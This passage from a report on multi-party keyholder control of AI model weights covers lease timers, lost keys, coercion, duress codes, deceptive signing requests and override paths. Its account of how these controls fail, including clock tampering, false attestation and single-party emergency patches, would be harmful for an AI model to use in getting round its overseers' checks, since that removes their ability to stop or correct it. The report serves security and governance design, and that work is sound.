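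Trach and colleagues describe two ways an operator could keep using a lease after it expires. The operator could set back or slow the clock so that the enclave doesn't detect that the lease has ended. The operator could also pause the program just after it checks the lease and resume it later, so that it sends out results after the lease has expired.

T-Lease works because an operator has to interrupt the enclave to tamper with the timer. It detects interruptions and then checks the timer again. It checks the timer's speed by timing a series of instructions whose duration the operator can't control. It also checks the lease and sends the result in a single step, which the processor cancels if anything interrupts it. The timer slowed programs by no more than 5% in most tests. T-Lease relies on features of certain Intel processors, so AI chips would need their own method.

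An attacker can also make a clock run fast. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) examines a system in which enclaves on several machines help one another keep the right time. It shows that one compromised machine could make the clocks on honest machines jump arbitrarily far into the future, and that those machines then passed the error on to others. If a data centre used such a system for leases, an attacker who controlled one machine might be able to make every lease expire. A newer protocol, *TriHaRd* (2025), is designed to resist such attacks, and its developers tested it on three machines, one of them malicious.

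Clock errors can cause failures even without an attacker. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its virtual machines fail to get a licence if their clock differs from the licence server's by more than ten minutes, and that this often happens when one of the clocks doesn't adjust for daylight saving time. NVIDIA lists the problem as "not a bug" because the check is meant to stop customers from winding back their clocks. Many machines could fail this check on the same night, and the figures for accidental stops don't include shared failures of this kind.

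The connection that carries renewals is another target. The owner of the machines gains nothing by cutting it, but an outsider could shut the model off without breaking into the data centre, by blocking messages from two of the five keyholders until approval expires. Petrie recommends planning other routes in advance, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

Renewing a licence is also harder in an isolated data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to flow in but not out, so that nobody can use it to steal the model's weights. But in Petrie's design for embedded off-switches, the chip has to send out its nonces, about 10 kilobytes at a time. One version of the security block might avoid this by building each nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used, so that the authoriser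 could in principle work out the next nonce without receiving anything from the chip. That version needs permanent memory on the chip, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable the high-voltage supply that writes to it.

The authoriser's signing key needs protection from both theft and loss. A thief could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key. If every copy were destroyed, nobody could issue another licence, and all the chips that depended on the key would stop permanently.

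## What happens when a key is lost?

Losing every copy of an authoriser's key would be an extreme accident. More often, one keyholder breaks a device, forgets a password or leaves a job without handing anything over. The other keyholders then need to know whether the key can be recovered.

A key that is temporarily unreachable, because its owner is on a plane or has lost power, delays the group's decision. After a permanent loss, the group stays one keyholder short until it replaces the key. The two cases look the same at first because the keyholder doesn't respond in either. A monthly roll-call, in which each keyholder signs a harmless test message, would help the group tell them apart before an emergency.

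The consequences also depend on what the key does. In the five-keyholder example, each key gives its holder one vote, so losing two keys stalls decisions. If the keyholders had split the key that decrypts the weights, losing two shares could destroy the model.

### How often are too few keys available?

The earlier figures for deadlock assumed that each of the five keys is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. On that assumption, the chance that exactly j keys are unavailable is

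C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of five. There are ten ways to choose two keys, for instance, so the chance for two is 10 × 0.0025 × 0.857, or 2.14%.

| Keys unavailable | Chance | Rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.38% | None |
| 1 | 20.36% | 5-of-5 |
| 2 | 2.14% | 5-of-5 and 4-of-5 |
| 3 or more | 0.12% | 5-of-5, 4-of-5 and 3-of-5 |

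Adding up the rows in which a rule fails gives 22.6% for 5-of-5, 2.3% for 4-of-5 and 0.12% for 3-of-5.

These figures are too low because a single event, such as a flood, a war or a faulty update to a security device that three keyholders all use, can remove several keys at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that removes three keys together. The chance of deadlock rises only slightly under 5-of-5, to 23.4%, and to 3.2% under 4-of-5. Under 3-of-5 it rises to 1.1%, more than nine times the original figure. The more spare keys a group has, the more its remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a sixth keyholder who uses the same device in the same city adds little protection.

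Permanent losses also accumulate. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost in any year and nobody replaces lost keys, there is a 7.5% chance that at least two of the five are gone after ten years, which would deadlock a 4-of-5 rule permanently. If the keyholders replace any lost key at the end of each year, only two losses in the same year can cause a deadlock, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1%.

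### The cryptologists' election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading society of academic cryptographers, had to rerun an election because one person lost a key. The election was for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Members voted online for a month, until 16 November, using Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots.

Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. This was meant to stop any two trustees from secretly reading individual votes. But one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the notice in which the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that nobody could compute the result.

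The association threw out the first vote and ran a second from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that it also changed the rule to 2-of-3 and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

If each trustee is unavailable 5% of the time, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of failure from 14.3% to 0.7%. But any two trustees can now read individual votes, which the old rule prevented. heise online's *WTF* describes this as a slight weakening of security. The change was probably right for this election, since one of the association's trustees had already lost a key.

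The mistake cost about five weeks, because the voters could simply vote again.

### A safe that would not open

In February 2020 a broken safe delayed a ceremony that helps protect the internet's address system. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after the master key for DNSSEC, a set of digital signatures that let computers check that an internet address is genuine. IANA keeps the key in special hardware inside safes. Volunteers called Trusted Community Representatives hold physical keys to deposit boxes containing electronic cards for the ceremony. Staff and volunteers hold the ceremony several times a year to sign the next set of working keys.

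The day before the ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff doing routine maintenance found that a safe's security mechanism had failed. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) explains that the contents were not at risk and that Virginia had a complete replica of the site. Repairs began on Friday and overran. On Saturday evening, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony was rescheduled for midnight UTC, about three days late.

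The delay of a few days did not stop any internet service because, according to Domain Incite (2020), the working keys are normally signed a quarter in advance.

The pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling to either site for the next ceremony, in April, so the replica could not make up for their absence. Without a ceremony, Domain Incite reports, checks of DNSSEC signatures would have begun to fail in July. Staff considered drilling open the deposit boxes, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four representatives sent their keys to the staff, who acted for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). ICANN, the organisation responsible for the ceremony, broadcast it online. The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of three.

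Both solutions would have drawbacks for AI. Sending the keys to staff kept the service running, but it gave one organisation keys that outsiders normally hold. Signing nine months ahead allowed more time, but if AI keyholders signed nine months of leases in advance, they could not stop a faulty model during that period by refusing to renew.

### The Parity wallets

In the worst of the three cases, no key was lost. The software company Parity offered wallets for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that needed several owners' signatures to make a payment. All such wallets created after 20 July 2017 relied on one shared piece of code, the library, stored on the blockchain.

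Parity had left the library without an owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 claimed ownership and triggered a function that deleted it. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in GitHub's *anyone can kill your contract*. The wallets' owners still had all their keys, but the code that made payments was gone. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* reports Parity's count of 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth $162 million. According to the law firm Proskauer, another user had recommended in August that the library be claimed to prevent this, but Parity had not done so.

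Afri Schoedon, a Parity employee, proposed a rescue in April 2018. *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (Schoedon, 2018) would have restored the library in a repaired form that nobody could claim or delete. This required a hard fork, a change to the rules of the whole network, which could split Ethereum in two if some users refused to adopt it.

Supporters pointed out that the rescue would take nothing from anyone else. They also had a precedent in Ethereum's 2016 hard fork, which returned money stolen from an investment fund called the DAO. Opponents replied that the blockchain was valuable because nobody could rewrite it, and that rescuing some victims but not others would invite corruption. A slim majority opposed the rescue in an online poll weighted by wealth, according to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has 'no intention of splitting Ethereum' over 513,000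 stranded ETH*. Critics complained that people could vote with their frozen ether and that the poll was easy to manipulate. Parity then said it would not split the network.

Hacking Distributed (2017) warned that under a more general remedy, which would let people revive deleted code, other programs could no longer rely on the code at a given address staying the same. Someone might win users' trust with a harmless program, delete it, and put a malicious one at the same address.

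Parity's wallet software switched to a different design for new shared wallets. A much later change, described in *EIP-6780* (Ballet, Buterin and Feist, 2023), stopped the delete function from removing a program's code unless the program was created in the same transaction. This would have prevented the accident, but it does not help the victims. Eight years after the accident, the ether was still frozen and worth about $1.7 billion, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *I accidentally killed it*. Some owners now propose destroying the frozen ether and being compensated gradually from the network's transaction fees.

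A fatal bug in the enclave that counts the five keyholders' signatures could have the same effect, whatever the threshold. Five organisations could agree on a rescue more easily than Ethereum's users could, but someone would need the technical ability to bypass the broken enclave, and they could also use that ability when the enclave was working.

### Spare and refreshed shares

The simplest protection is for each keyholder to store a backup of its key in another place. The backup adds no vote, so the threshold doesn't change, but a thief could steal the key from either place.

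A group that shares a secret can create spare shares. In the example of Shamir's method, the secret was 7 and the shares were points on the line y = 7 + 3x, so a fourth point, (4, 19), would be a spare. If five keyholders with a threshold of four put two spare shares in vaults, the rule becomes 4-of-7, and the chance that too few shares are available falls from 2.3% to about 0.02%. But whoever controls both vaults then needs only two willing keyholders. Blocking an action also takes four missing shares instead of two, so people can use the spares to override a deliberate refusal as well as to replace a broken device.

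Refreshing protects against a thief who collects shares slowly over several years. It gives everybody a new share of the same secret:

1. Each keyholder secretly chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at zero, and sends every other keyholder its height at that person's position.
2. Everyone adds the heights they receive, and the height of their own line, to their existing share.
3. Once enough keyholders confirm that the new shares work, everyone deletes the old ones.

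Suppose the random lines add up to y = 2x. The shares 10, 13 and 16 become 12, 17 and 22, which lie on the line y = 7 + 5x, so the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the first keyholder's old share and the second keyholder's new one would have the points (1, 10) and (2, 17). The line through them crosses the y-axis at 3 instead of 7. With a threshold of four, the keyholders do the same with cubic curves.

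Refreshing is especially useful when other equipment depends on the key. Ansari notes that in Petrie's design for off-switches inside AI chips, the factory writes the public keys permanently into memory. Those chips could not accept a different key, but the authorisers could still change the shares of the matching private key.

The procedure gives a saboteur a chance to destroy the secret. A keyholder could choose a line that doesn't cross the axis at zero, which would leave everyone with shares of the wrong secret, so the software has to check each contribution. An attacker could also cut two of the five keyholders off from the network during a refresh. If the other three deleted their old shares, only three new shares and two old ones would remain, and neither set would meet the threshold of four. Keyholders must therefore wait for at least four confirmations before deleting their old shares.

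### Replacing a keyholder

When a keyholder loses a key that only signs votes, the others can approve a replacement. If the auditor loses such a key under the 4-of-5 rule, the other four keyholders sign an order for the key service to replace the auditor's old public key with a new one.

Replacing a lost share of a secret takes more work, because the other keyholders must rebuild it without revealing their own shares. Suppose the third keyholder in the small example loses the share 16. The first two hold 10 and 13, and either could work out the secret if the other sent over a share. They disguise their shares by adding the heights of a random line that is zero at the third position, such as y = 4x − 12. Its heights at the first two positions are −8 and −4, so they send the replacement keyholder 2 and 9. The line through those points has a height of 16 at the third position, which is the missing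 share. It crosses the vertical axis at −5, so the replacement keyholder doesn't learn that the secret is 7.

The group should then refresh all the shares, so that the lost one is useless if somebody finds it. (CCF, Microsoft's software for running jointly governed services in enclaves, has recovery shares for a related purpose.)

A group could misuse the replacement procedure to remove a keyholder who is still available. Four keyholders who dislike the auditor could claim that its device had failed and appoint someone friendlier. The four could already approve anything without the auditor, but if one of them later wanted to object, the auditor could no longer support the objection.

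The rule also fails when two keys are gone, because only three keyholders are left to approve a replacement. Letting three keyholders replace the others would effectively lower the threshold for every decision, since they could remove two critics, appoint two allies and then have all five votes. As a safeguard, each organisation could choose its own replacement, so that the others could confirm the loss of the auditor's key but not choose the auditor's successor. That works only while the organisation still exists and somebody can prove that they speak for it.

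A lower threshold for replacing lost keys also works only when keyholders approve actions by voting. If a secret takes four shares to reconstruct and only three survive, the remaining keyholders can't recreate a fourth, even if they all agree to. Secret sharing prevents anyone with too few shares from recovering the secret, including honest keyholders.

### Guardians and a public delay

Another method gives a keyholder the chance to prove that it still has its key. The auditor might appoint five guardians in advance, such as a law firm, a bank and three former directors. If the auditor loses its key, recovery works like this:

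1. Three of the five guardians request a replacement key.
2. The key service announces the request to all the keyholders and the public.
3. A waiting period begins, perhaps seven days.
4. If the auditor cancels the request with its old key, nothing changes.
5. Otherwise, the new key takes over the auditor's vote.

The guardians can't approve actions on the model or replace an auditor who is paying attention. This makes the method safer than a vote by the other keyholders, who may benefit from getting rid of the auditor.

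The weakness of letting guardians replace a key after a delay is that an owner who can't respond looks the same as one who has lost the key. Three corrupt guardians could wait until the auditor's staff were on holiday, or an attacker could cut off the auditor's internet connection for a week. A war might also cut the auditor off without anyone planning it. A longer delay gives the auditor more time to respond, but after a real loss it also means that the auditor's vote stays empty for longer, and until it is filled every other keyholder has a veto.

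A thief who has the auditor's old key can also cancel every honest attempt to replace it. The designers could let all five guardians together override a cancellation, but the guardians could then take the vote from an auditor who was present and objecting. Each keyholder's guardians also need to be independent of the other keyholders' guardians. If the developer and the auditor both chose the same law firm and the same bank, an attacker who corrupted those two would need only one more guardian from each group to gain two of the five votes.

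### Losing the key to the weights

If two of the five keyholders lose their signing keys, the weights stay locked. The key service still has the key that unlocks the weights, so a procedure for replacing keyholders can end the deadlock.

However, the service itself can fail. If only one machine holds the weights' key, a broken processor could make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable, even if all five keyholders sign. The service therefore needs copies in several places, though each copy gives thieves another target. Ideally the copies run on different makes of hardware, so that one fault can't disable them all.

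Splitting the weights' key among the five keyholders would avoid dependence on one service, but it would make lost shares much more serious. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two keyholders can block access by refusing, but they can change their minds later. If they destroy their shares instead, and there are no backups, nobody can decrypt the weights again. Without backups, any two keyholders would therefore have the power to delete the model, which the group may never have intended.

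A running copy might offer a last chance to recover the weights, because its enclave holds them in readable form. The enclave could encrypt them again under a new key, but only if its approved code already included that function. The keyholders would have to add the function before losing their shares and strictly limit who could use it, since it could also help a thief copy the weights. They would also have to use it before a power failure or an expired lease shut the machine down.

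If no readable copy survives, the developer has to train the model again. Unlike the cryptologists' second election, this could take months and cost a great deal. The new model would also probably behave somewhat differently, so the keyholders would need to test it before approving it.

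## What happens when a keyholder is coerced or deceived?

Unlike a keyholder who has lost a key, one who is threatened or misunderstands a request can still produce a genuine signature, which the key service will count like any other.

Keyholders are sometimes coerced with violence. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) describes how kidnappers in France in 2025 seized the co-founder of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, along with his partner, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. In the United States, attackers allegedly held an investor captive to get the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. When such an attack works, the payment is technically valid and nobody can reverse it. Keyholders can also be coerced without violence, for example by a court order or an employer's threat to dismiss them.

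Joint control makes each keyholder a less rewarding target, because no one can release a model's weights alone. But kidnappers can still use one hostage to pressure the others.

### Forced approval and forced refusal

A coercer needs k keyholders to force an approval but only a blocking set to prevent one. If each of the five keyholders independently has a 5% chance of giving in to coercion, the arithmetic is the same as for unavailable keys.

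| Rule | Keyholders needed to force approval | Chance | Keyholders needed to force refusal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Raising the threshold always lowers the risk of forced approval and increases the risk of forced refusal. The sum of the two risks is lowest at 3-of-5, but the sum is the right measure only if both outcomes are equally harmful. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 cuts the chance of forced approval by about 0.11 percentage points and adds about 2.14 points to the chance of forced refusal, so the higher threshold is better only if a forced approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a forced refusal. That may well be true for a release of the weights, because a thief can keep the copy forever, whereas a blocked release can go ahead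 once the coercion ends. For an urgent repair, a forced refusal could easily be more harmful than a forced approval.

The 5% figure has a precedent in the ceremony that protects the internet's address system. Kolkman (2015), in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, quotes the ceremony's design target that conspirators should have less than one chance in a million of compromising the master key if 5% of the participants are dishonest. With five keyholders, only a 5-of-5 rule meets that target, at 1 in 3.2 million. A 4-of-5 rule gives about 1 in 33,000. Both 5% figures are assumptions, and the ceremony's figure is for dishonest participants, not coerced ones.

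### When several keyholders count as one

Adding keyholders reduces both risks only if a coercer has to work on each keyholder separately. Suppose the developer, the cloud company and one of the regulators are in the same country. Under the 4-of-5 rule, that country's government can block anything and needs only one more signature to approve anything. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it wouldn't need the extra signature. A shared supplier causes the same problem. If four keyholders keep their signing servers with one cloud company, an administrator there may be able to use or disable all four keys.

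In 2023, a single order from the High Court of England and Wales led the keyholders of Oasis, a finance service, to help recover stolen cryptocurrency. A thief had taken about $320 million from another service, Wormhole, and put some of it into Oasis. As White explains in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi*, four of Oasis's twelve keyholders could change its software, and they were probably all employees of one company. After the order, Oasis added a new keyholder, almost certainly the trading firm that had covered Wormhole's losses. The new keyholder took back about $140 million. White suspects that Oasis wanted the order as legal cover, so this may have been closer to cooperation than coercion. In Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, an analyst says the British authorities could compel Oasis because it was a private company based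 in Britain.

The nine founding states in the international project Forethought describes look much more independent. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving in to a coercer, the coercer would have about a 1 in 870,000 chance of controlling the six needed to decrypt the weights, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of controlling the four needed to block decryption.

But five of the nine (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Together they could block any decryption, and they would need only one of the other four states to decrypt. If there is also a 1% chance that a single source of pressure moves all five, the chance of forced decryption rises to about 1 in 540, roughly 1,600 times the earlier figure, and the chance of forced refusal rises to about 1 in 94.

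That 1% figure is invented, and five governments don't normally give in together. The proposal includes them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which make cooperation easier but their votes less independent. Under the proposal, the other democracies would ideally form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. This would help them check American power but would also create another group that might act together.

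The number of keyholders is a worse measure of protection than the smallest number of separate orders or threats that would produce enough signatures, which was one for Oasis.

Spreading keyholders across countries also fails if someone in one country can bypass them. IANA chooses the volunteers for its ceremony partly for geographic diversity and excludes anyone from the organisations that manage the internet's root. But Kolkman explains that in an emergency ICANN's staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards inside. The volunteers would then discover this from the damaged boxes and bags. Since both sites are in the United States, an American order to the staff might be enough to get the key, even if the volunteers abroad objected.

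### Duress codes

A duress code is a second password that seems to work normally but secretly calls for help. With some office alarms, an employee forced to let in an intruder might type the usual PIN with its last two digits reversed, which switches off the alarm and sends a silent alert.

For an AI keyholder, the code could unlock the device that signs approvals. The device would send an encrypted status message with every signature, so that a warning looked the same as an all-clear. Giving each keyholder a second signing key for emergencies would be less safe, because a coercer could see that the signature didn't match the keyholder's normal public key.

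Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, examine how duress-password schemes fail. They assume the attacker knows how the scheme works, watches what the victim types, and can make the victim log in more than once. A scheme with one normal and one duress password works well against an attacker who must avoid any alarm. But an attacker who needs only one successful login can demand two logins with different passwords, one of which must be the normal one. The attacker can also make the victim write down both passwords, and by picking one at random, the attacker avoids the alarm half the time.

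They suggest two improvements:

- The system could lock the account whenever someone enters two different valid passwords within a short time, regardless of which came first. This stops an attacker who has to leave soon, such as a robber at a cash machine, but not an employer or a government that can wait.
- The password could be five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words acting as a duress code. The victim then never runs out of duress codes, and most typing mistakes produce a non-word, which the system simply rejects.

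Joint control strengthens the two-password scheme. If a coercer has to force four keyholders and picks one of each person's two passwords at random, the chance that all four are real is 1 in 16. When the service does nothing, it can also display a plausible message that it is still waiting for another signature. The message stops being plausible if the coercer controls enough keyholders to know that all the required signatures are in, or if the signature count is public.

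The coercer can also check the result. If the coercer demands the weights, the service could release a decoy model, but the coercer could compare its answers with the real model's. Clark and Hengartner do not solve the general problem of producing convincing false responses. They also warn that a password reset lets the attacker bypass the duress code. Allowing guardians to replace a lost key creates a similar weakness, because a coercer could force three of them to request a new key and stop the auditor from cancelling it.

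A duress code does not protect against forced refusal, where the coercer wants the keyholder to do nothing. The keyholder would need another way to send a warning.

Using a duress code may carry a legal risk when the coercer is a government. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) analyses a device whose duress password can replace its contents with something harmless. Under the paper's framework, a government could make someone enter a password, but that person would be free to enter the duress password. This is a theoretical result about an idealised device, and a keyholder could not safely assume that a court would agree.

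There is little evidence on how people would use these codes under threat. Clark and Hengartner analysed their schemes on paper and called for user studies. *ARMOR* (2026) suggests a way to add a silent alarm to its password system but did not evaluate it. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people, who thought duress passwords would be useful for critical institutions and for personal accounts such as banking. The survey measured opinions of the idea and did not test whether a frightened person would remember the code or dare to use it.

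*Chill-Pass* (2016) distinguishes attacks that force someone to hand over a secret from attacks that force them to log in personally. Earlier researchers had addressed the first by training people in a task they can perform but not explain, so they can't pass it on. Defending against the second requires detecting coercion, usually through bodily signs of stress. But a real emergency would also stress the people who hold keys to an AI system, so the system might refuse their signatures just when they were needed.

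### Splitting, delaying, hiding and resigning keys

Each organisation can divide its own vote. Suppose each of the five parties lets any two of three officers sign for it, and each officer has an independent 5% chance of giving in. A coercer then has only a 0.7% chance of controlling a given party. Under the 4-of-5 rule, forced refusal falls from 2.3% to about 0.05%, and forced approval becomes even less likely than before. This protects against threats to individuals, but an order to the whole organisation can still reach all three officers. (The on-call deputies suggested earlier make forced approval easier, because either the keyholder or the deputy can sign alone. The chance of obtaining a given party's signature nearly doubles, to 9.75%.)

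A timelock gives the other keyholders time to notice a forced approval and cancel it. A kidnapper would have to hold the victims for days instead of minutes. Oasis had a 30-minute delay on software changes, but the keyholders who could make those changes could also alter the delay, and they set it to zero. Any change to a timelock should therefore have to wait out the existing delay. Designers must also decide who can cancel. If any one keyholder can cancel, a coercer needs only one victim to block every action, but if cancelling takes four signatures, the delay gives little protection.

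Keeping keyholders' identities secret makes them harder to find, but White points out that it also makes them harder to scrutinise, since outsiders couldn't tell whether five anonymous keyholders all worked for the same company. IANA instead publishes each volunteer's name and country under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. The criteria also allow volunteers who attend the regular ceremonies to be retired after five years, with at most one such replacement per ceremony. This rotation limits what an attacker gains from a long campaign to corrupt or frighten one person, but five years leaves plenty of time for that, and every replacement gives the attacker a chance to get a friendly keyholder appointed.

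A keyholder who feels threatened could also resign and destroy the key. That prevents a forced signature but has the same effect as losing the key, so under the 4-of-5 rule a coercer could cause deadlock by making two keyholders resign. Lowering the threshold to 3-of-4 after the first resignation would keep a second from causing deadlock, but it would also let a coercer make approval easier by driving someone out. IANA expects volunteers who can no longer do the job to resign but requires them to continue until a replacement takes over. A coerced keyholder, by contrast, needs to be able to suspend the key immediately, before a successor is chosen.

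Research on protecting cryptocurrency treats coercion as an expected risk. *Risk Framework for Bitcoin Custody Operation with the Revault Protocol* (2021) lists coercing and corrupting a participant as separate routes to the same attack. It suggests that the law can deter malicious employees, though this wouldn't help someone acting under threat. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a hidden trigger that moves money into a recovery wallet spread over several places. An AI keyholder could have a similar trigger that makes the key to the weights available only to a larger, more widely spread group. The paper says its design doesn't protect against operators who are tired, make mistakes or are deceived.

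### When signers approve the wrong thing

One false request can deceive several keyholders at once, whereas coercing them usually requires threatening each one. In October 2024, thieves stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, where, according to Halborn, any three of eleven keyholders could approve important changes. CryptoPotato's *Radiant Capital Releases Post-Mortem Analysis of $50M Attack* reports that three developers signed over control of the service while thinking they were signing a routine adjustment.

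Four months later, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), a provisional account from the day of the theft, reports that the signers there also believed they were approving routine transactions. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, staff realised something was wrong only after the money had moved.

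Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* reports that Radiant's software automatically paused the service on two other networks within 22 seconds of the first theft. The thieves still took about $18 million from one of them 80 seconds after its pause, because the pause stopped ordinary use but not changes to the service's code. Rekt's *Radiant Capital* (2024) reports that Radiant made no public statement for two hours, then announced that it had paused its markets on Base and Ethereum's main network. Hacken adds that Radiant removed the compromised signers from the remaining networks only after 4 hours and 27 minutes. An order to stop a model would fail in the same way if someone had already tricked the keyholders into handing over the power to restart it.

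After the theft, Radiant moved to a 4-of-7 rule, according to Digital Money Box (2024). If each signer has an independent 5% chance of being fooled, this cuts the risk of a fraudulent approval from 1.5% to 0.02%. But the signers' mistakes may not be independent. OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* quotes a developer as saying that Radiant's signers used different devices and software and simulated every transaction. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* argues that decoding the request on a clean second device would have revealed the real action. Both may be right, since a simulation doesn't help if its result appears on a compromised screen.

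Independent checks help keyholders reject deceptive requests. Suppose each of the five keyholders has a 50% chance of spotting a deceptive request. Under the 4-of-5 rule, two refusals stop it, so the group rejects it 81% of the time. If all five rely on one dashboard that has a 50% chance of revealing the deception, the group rejects it only 50% of the time, whatever the threshold.

Faulty software can defeat a high signature threshold even when no one is tricked. Narula (2026) describes a theft on Liquid, a network whose bitcoin reserves need signatures from 11 of 15 keyholders. A fault in how the network checked transactions let an attacker create coins from nothing.

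Keyholders who approve a new version of a model sign a short fingerprint of an enormous file, which tells them nothing about what the file does. An independent check could work like this:

1. Each keyholder gets the file and computes its fingerprint on its own computer, using software from a source the others don't share.
2. The keyholder runs its own tests on the model.
3. A separate signing device shows the requested action in words, along with the fingerprint. The keyholder compares both with its own results.
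4. The signature covers only that action and expires after a set time.

The developer may not want to give competitors or foreign regulators the file, so some keyholders might have to run their tests inside an enclave. If all five keyholders use the same AI assistant to summarise the changes, they again rely on a single source of information.

The expiry date in the last step would have helped Drift, an exchange that lost about $285 million in April 2026. Any change needed approval from only two of its five keyholders. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that attackers spent months winning the staff's trust, then got two keyholders to sign approvals in advance without realising what they were for. The approvals never expired, and changes took effect immediately. SecurityWeek reports that the second signature on the decisive change came within one second,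 which left no time to check it properly. Crowell & Moring recommends giving approvers independently verified information and waiting 24 to 72 hours before carrying out major actions. Even 24 hours could be too long for an urgent repair to an AI model.

### Should a duress signal stop the AI system?

If one duress signal stopped the model, the coercer would immediately know that the keyholder had sent it, and might retaliate. Forcing a shutdown would also be easier, because a coercer would need to control only one keyholder. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of success would rise from 2.3% to 22.6%.

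Keyholders could also abuse the signal. An auditor who had lost a vote could claim to be under threat, and the others would find the claim hard to disprove and awkward to punish. Someone who stole the code could shut down the service remotely.

Honest mistakes might be the most common problem with duress codes. If five keyholders each sign 20 decisions a month, they enter 1,200 passwords a year. If one in 1,000 of these is a duress code entered by accident, they will cause 1.2 false alarms a year. If real coercion happens once in 20 years, 96% of all alarms will be false.

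A less drastic response would be to block only actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing the weights or replacing a keyholder, and leave the approved model running. If these actions always had to wait 24 hours, a duress signal could cancel one without the coercer noticing until the next day. Meanwhile, the other keyholders could check on the person who sent the signal, preferably face to face. They should also review every signal afterwards and limit how many times one keyholder can block an action without evidence.

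Two duress signals are a much better reason to stop the model than one. Under the 4-of-5 rule, any two keyholders can already stop it by refusing to renew its lease, so treating two signals as an order to halt would let them stop it sooner without giving them a new veto.

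## How can an override give one party control again?

Joint control over an action is only as strong as the easiest way to take that action. Suppose a normal change to the model needs signatures from four of the five keyholders, but the developer can install an emergency patch with one key. The developer then controls changes to the model, and the other keyholders vote only when the developer chooses to ask them.

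One can express this as an effective threshold:

effective threshold for an action = the smallest number of independent parties who can bring it about by any path

A new path can only lower this number or leave it unchanged. The number also differs between actions. In the five-keyholder example, it is already one for stopping the model, because the cloud company controls the electricity.

### Counting every path

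The table lists possible paths to one result, a changed version of the model running somewhere.

| Path | Who has to cooperate | Independent parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | Any four keyholders | 4 |
| Key recovery, if three keyholders may replace the other two | Three keyholders | 3 |
| Emergency patch | The developer | 1 |
| Update to the key service's code | Whoever may approve the update | 1, if its supplier can update it alone |
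| False attestation | The chip maker | 1 |
| Physical attack on an enclave | The cloud company, or a thief inside its building | 1, with enough skill |

The chip maker holds none of the five keys, but it signs the certificates that make an enclave's attestation believable. It could therefore in principle certify a fake enclave, receive the weights and run an altered copy. It also signs updates to the firmware that the enclave relies on. The keyholders could configure the key service to accept only firmware that four of them have approved, but then an urgent security fix for the chips would need four signatures too.

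Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways for rival blocs of states to avoid trusting one supplier. Each bloc could make its own security processor, and the device would lock itself unless both processors gave the same output. Or each bloc could build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, since it would want to make one that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 and a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one altered device. If the saboteur has altered only one, the chance is 0.1%, but one device may be enough to copy a model out of the system.

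A lock can be installed without restricting anyone. In the 1960s the United States fitted its Minuteman missiles with locks that needed an eight-digit code from higher command. Blair, who had served in a Minuteman launch crew, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set every code to eight zeros because it worried more about a launch order failing than about an unauthorised launch. The US Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. The settings were secret, so outsiders could not check them at the time. Even on Blair's account, no single officer could have launched a missile, since a launch took several people, but the codes would not have given higher command the intended control. Keyholders of an AI system should test whether their lock rejects a request with too few signatures, and check whether the installer left a default password on it.

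### Why would one party's control matter?

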